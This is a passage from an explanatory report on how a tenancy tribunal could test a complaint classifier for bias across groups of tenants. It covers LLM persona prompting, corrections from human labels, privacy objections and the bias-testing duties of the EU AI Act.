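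The review took the lawyers only about three hours, so the tribunal could do a similar one. But these figures don't give the overall rate of label errors, because the researchers chose the passages where the model disagreed most strongly with the assistants. Such a review also can't find mistakes that the model and the annotators share, such as those a model makes when it has learned its annotators' bias. The tribunal's panel should therefore also review a random sample of complaints on which the classifier and the labels agree.

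### Asking a model to stand in for a group

Recruiting tenants from every group is slow and expensive, so a tribunal might be tempted to prompt a model to answer as a Black woman would, for example. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this approach by having 23 open-weight models rate short texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with the ratings of real annotators from the group. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators.

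Naming a group in the prompt brought the ratings of most base models, which had only been pre-trained, closer to that group's. Most people, however, use instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Telling these models to answer as a Black, Asian or female annotator moved their ratings further from that group's real ones on average. The effect was strongest for offensiveness ratings. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the prompt lowered agreement with Black annotators by 0.074 and with Black women by 0.087.

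The models seem to have applied a stereotype that women and Black people take offence more easily. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, women rated the comments only 0.003 higher than the average annotator, but the instruction-tuned models' ratings rose by 0.039 when they were told to answer as a woman. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 higher than average, while the models' ratings rose by 0.080 when they were told to answer as a Black person. Each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for individual texts are rough, but the pattern across thousands of texts is fairly convincing.

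Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for using models. They asked a model to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, rather than to answer as a member of that group, and compared its estimates with the answers of large samples of real people. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. One person's yes or no is a very noisy estimate of a percentage, while a model's estimates vary little.

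However, three to five answers are a weak benchmark. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the share among five randomly chosen women will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. The models' errors also grew for narrower groups and tended to be larger for less common ones. Amin and colleagues found that people were better than most models at predicting how non-binary people's answers would differ from men's. This weakness is serious because the tribunal wants to measure differences between groups. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to moral judgements. A model's estimate could help the tribunal choose which complaints to show tenants, but it is a poor substitute for asking them.

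### Sending human labels where the model is weakest

A more promising way to save money is to combine many model labels with a few human ones. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) use human labels to correct a model's average rating for each group. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{group average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - m_i)\right]$$

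Here $m_i$ is the model's rating of text $i$, and $h_i$ is a human's rating of it. The indicator $s_i$ is 1 if the researchers collected the human rating and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that they would collect it. If a text had a one in four chance of getting a human rating and got one, its correction counts four times, because it also represents similar texts that got none.

The researchers could then raise the probability for groups where they expected the model to be least accurate. The table shows GPT-5.2's average error in percentage points, compared with the ratings of all annotators.

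| Method | Politeness: over-50s | Politeness: all age groups | Offensiveness: over-50s | Offensiveness: all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with examples, no correction | 16.3 | 7.5 | over 24 | 14.2 |
| Correction, human labels at random | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction, human labels targeted | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

For offensiveness, most of the benefit came from the correction itself. Targeting helped the over-50s a little, since they received more of the labels, but it increased the average error across age groups on both tasks. With only 20 trials per method, the 0.4-point improvement on offensiveness could easily be due to chance. The tribunal would benefit from using the correction, but giving each group a fixed number of human labels is a simpler way to protect small groups than predicting where the model will fail.

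### Objections to testing by group

Testing by group can threaten privacy, because the tribunal needs to know tenants' ethnicity, health or religion to compare error rates, and a leak could expose people who came to it for help. Guessing these details from names avoids asking for them, but adds errors and leaves many people unclassified. The tribunal can reduce the risk by asking for volunteers, storing their answers apart from the case files and deleting them after the test. Volunteers may differ from other tenants, though, so the results would be less certain. Counterfactual pairs don't require any real tenant's personal details, which is a good reason to start with them.

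Testing by group can reveal that a classifier misses twice as many valid complaints from one set of tenants as from another, even when the categories are crude. "Asian", for example, covers people with family origins in dozens of countries, and tenants just under 50 differ little from those just over it. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics do little to predict how an individual annotator will label a text, but that finding is about annotators, and the tribunal is testing how a classifier treats the people it judges. Because the categories are crude, there is good reason to try several age cut-offs and to give less weight to a gap that appears with only one of them. There is also reason to read the classifier's errors for patterns that no list of groups would include, such as complaints that mention a child.

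A test stops being informative once developers train for it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A developer who had seen the tribunal's 280 pairs could teach the classifier to ignore names only in those sentences. For this reason, Bhargava and colleagues warn against tuning models to a fixed set of scenarios. An outside tester can keep the cases secret and replace some of them each time, although developers can still learn from repeated results. A target for equal error rates can also backfire, because a classifier can close the gap by missing more valid complaints from the better-served group. The tribunal should therefore set a maximum error rate for every group as well as a maximum gap between groups.

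### What European law requires

The tribunal's classifier would probably count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Annex III includes AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. A program that only sorted mail by department could fall outside this category, but labelling a text "unfair" is close to judging the merits. A tenants' union using the same classifier to sort its own letters would not be acting for a judicial authority.

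Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Annex IV requires their technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or a minimum sample size, or specify whether error rates or verdict rates should be equal.

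These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date they begin to apply to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

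Permission to use sensitive data for bias testing came sooner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. Providers of high-risk systems already had this permission, and the regulation extends it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. It applies only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January.

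As of December 2026, the tribunal and its supplier may use sensitive data to test the classifier if they meet these conditions. The Act's duty to look for bias will not apply to the supplier for another year, but discrimination law already applies to the tribunal's decisions.
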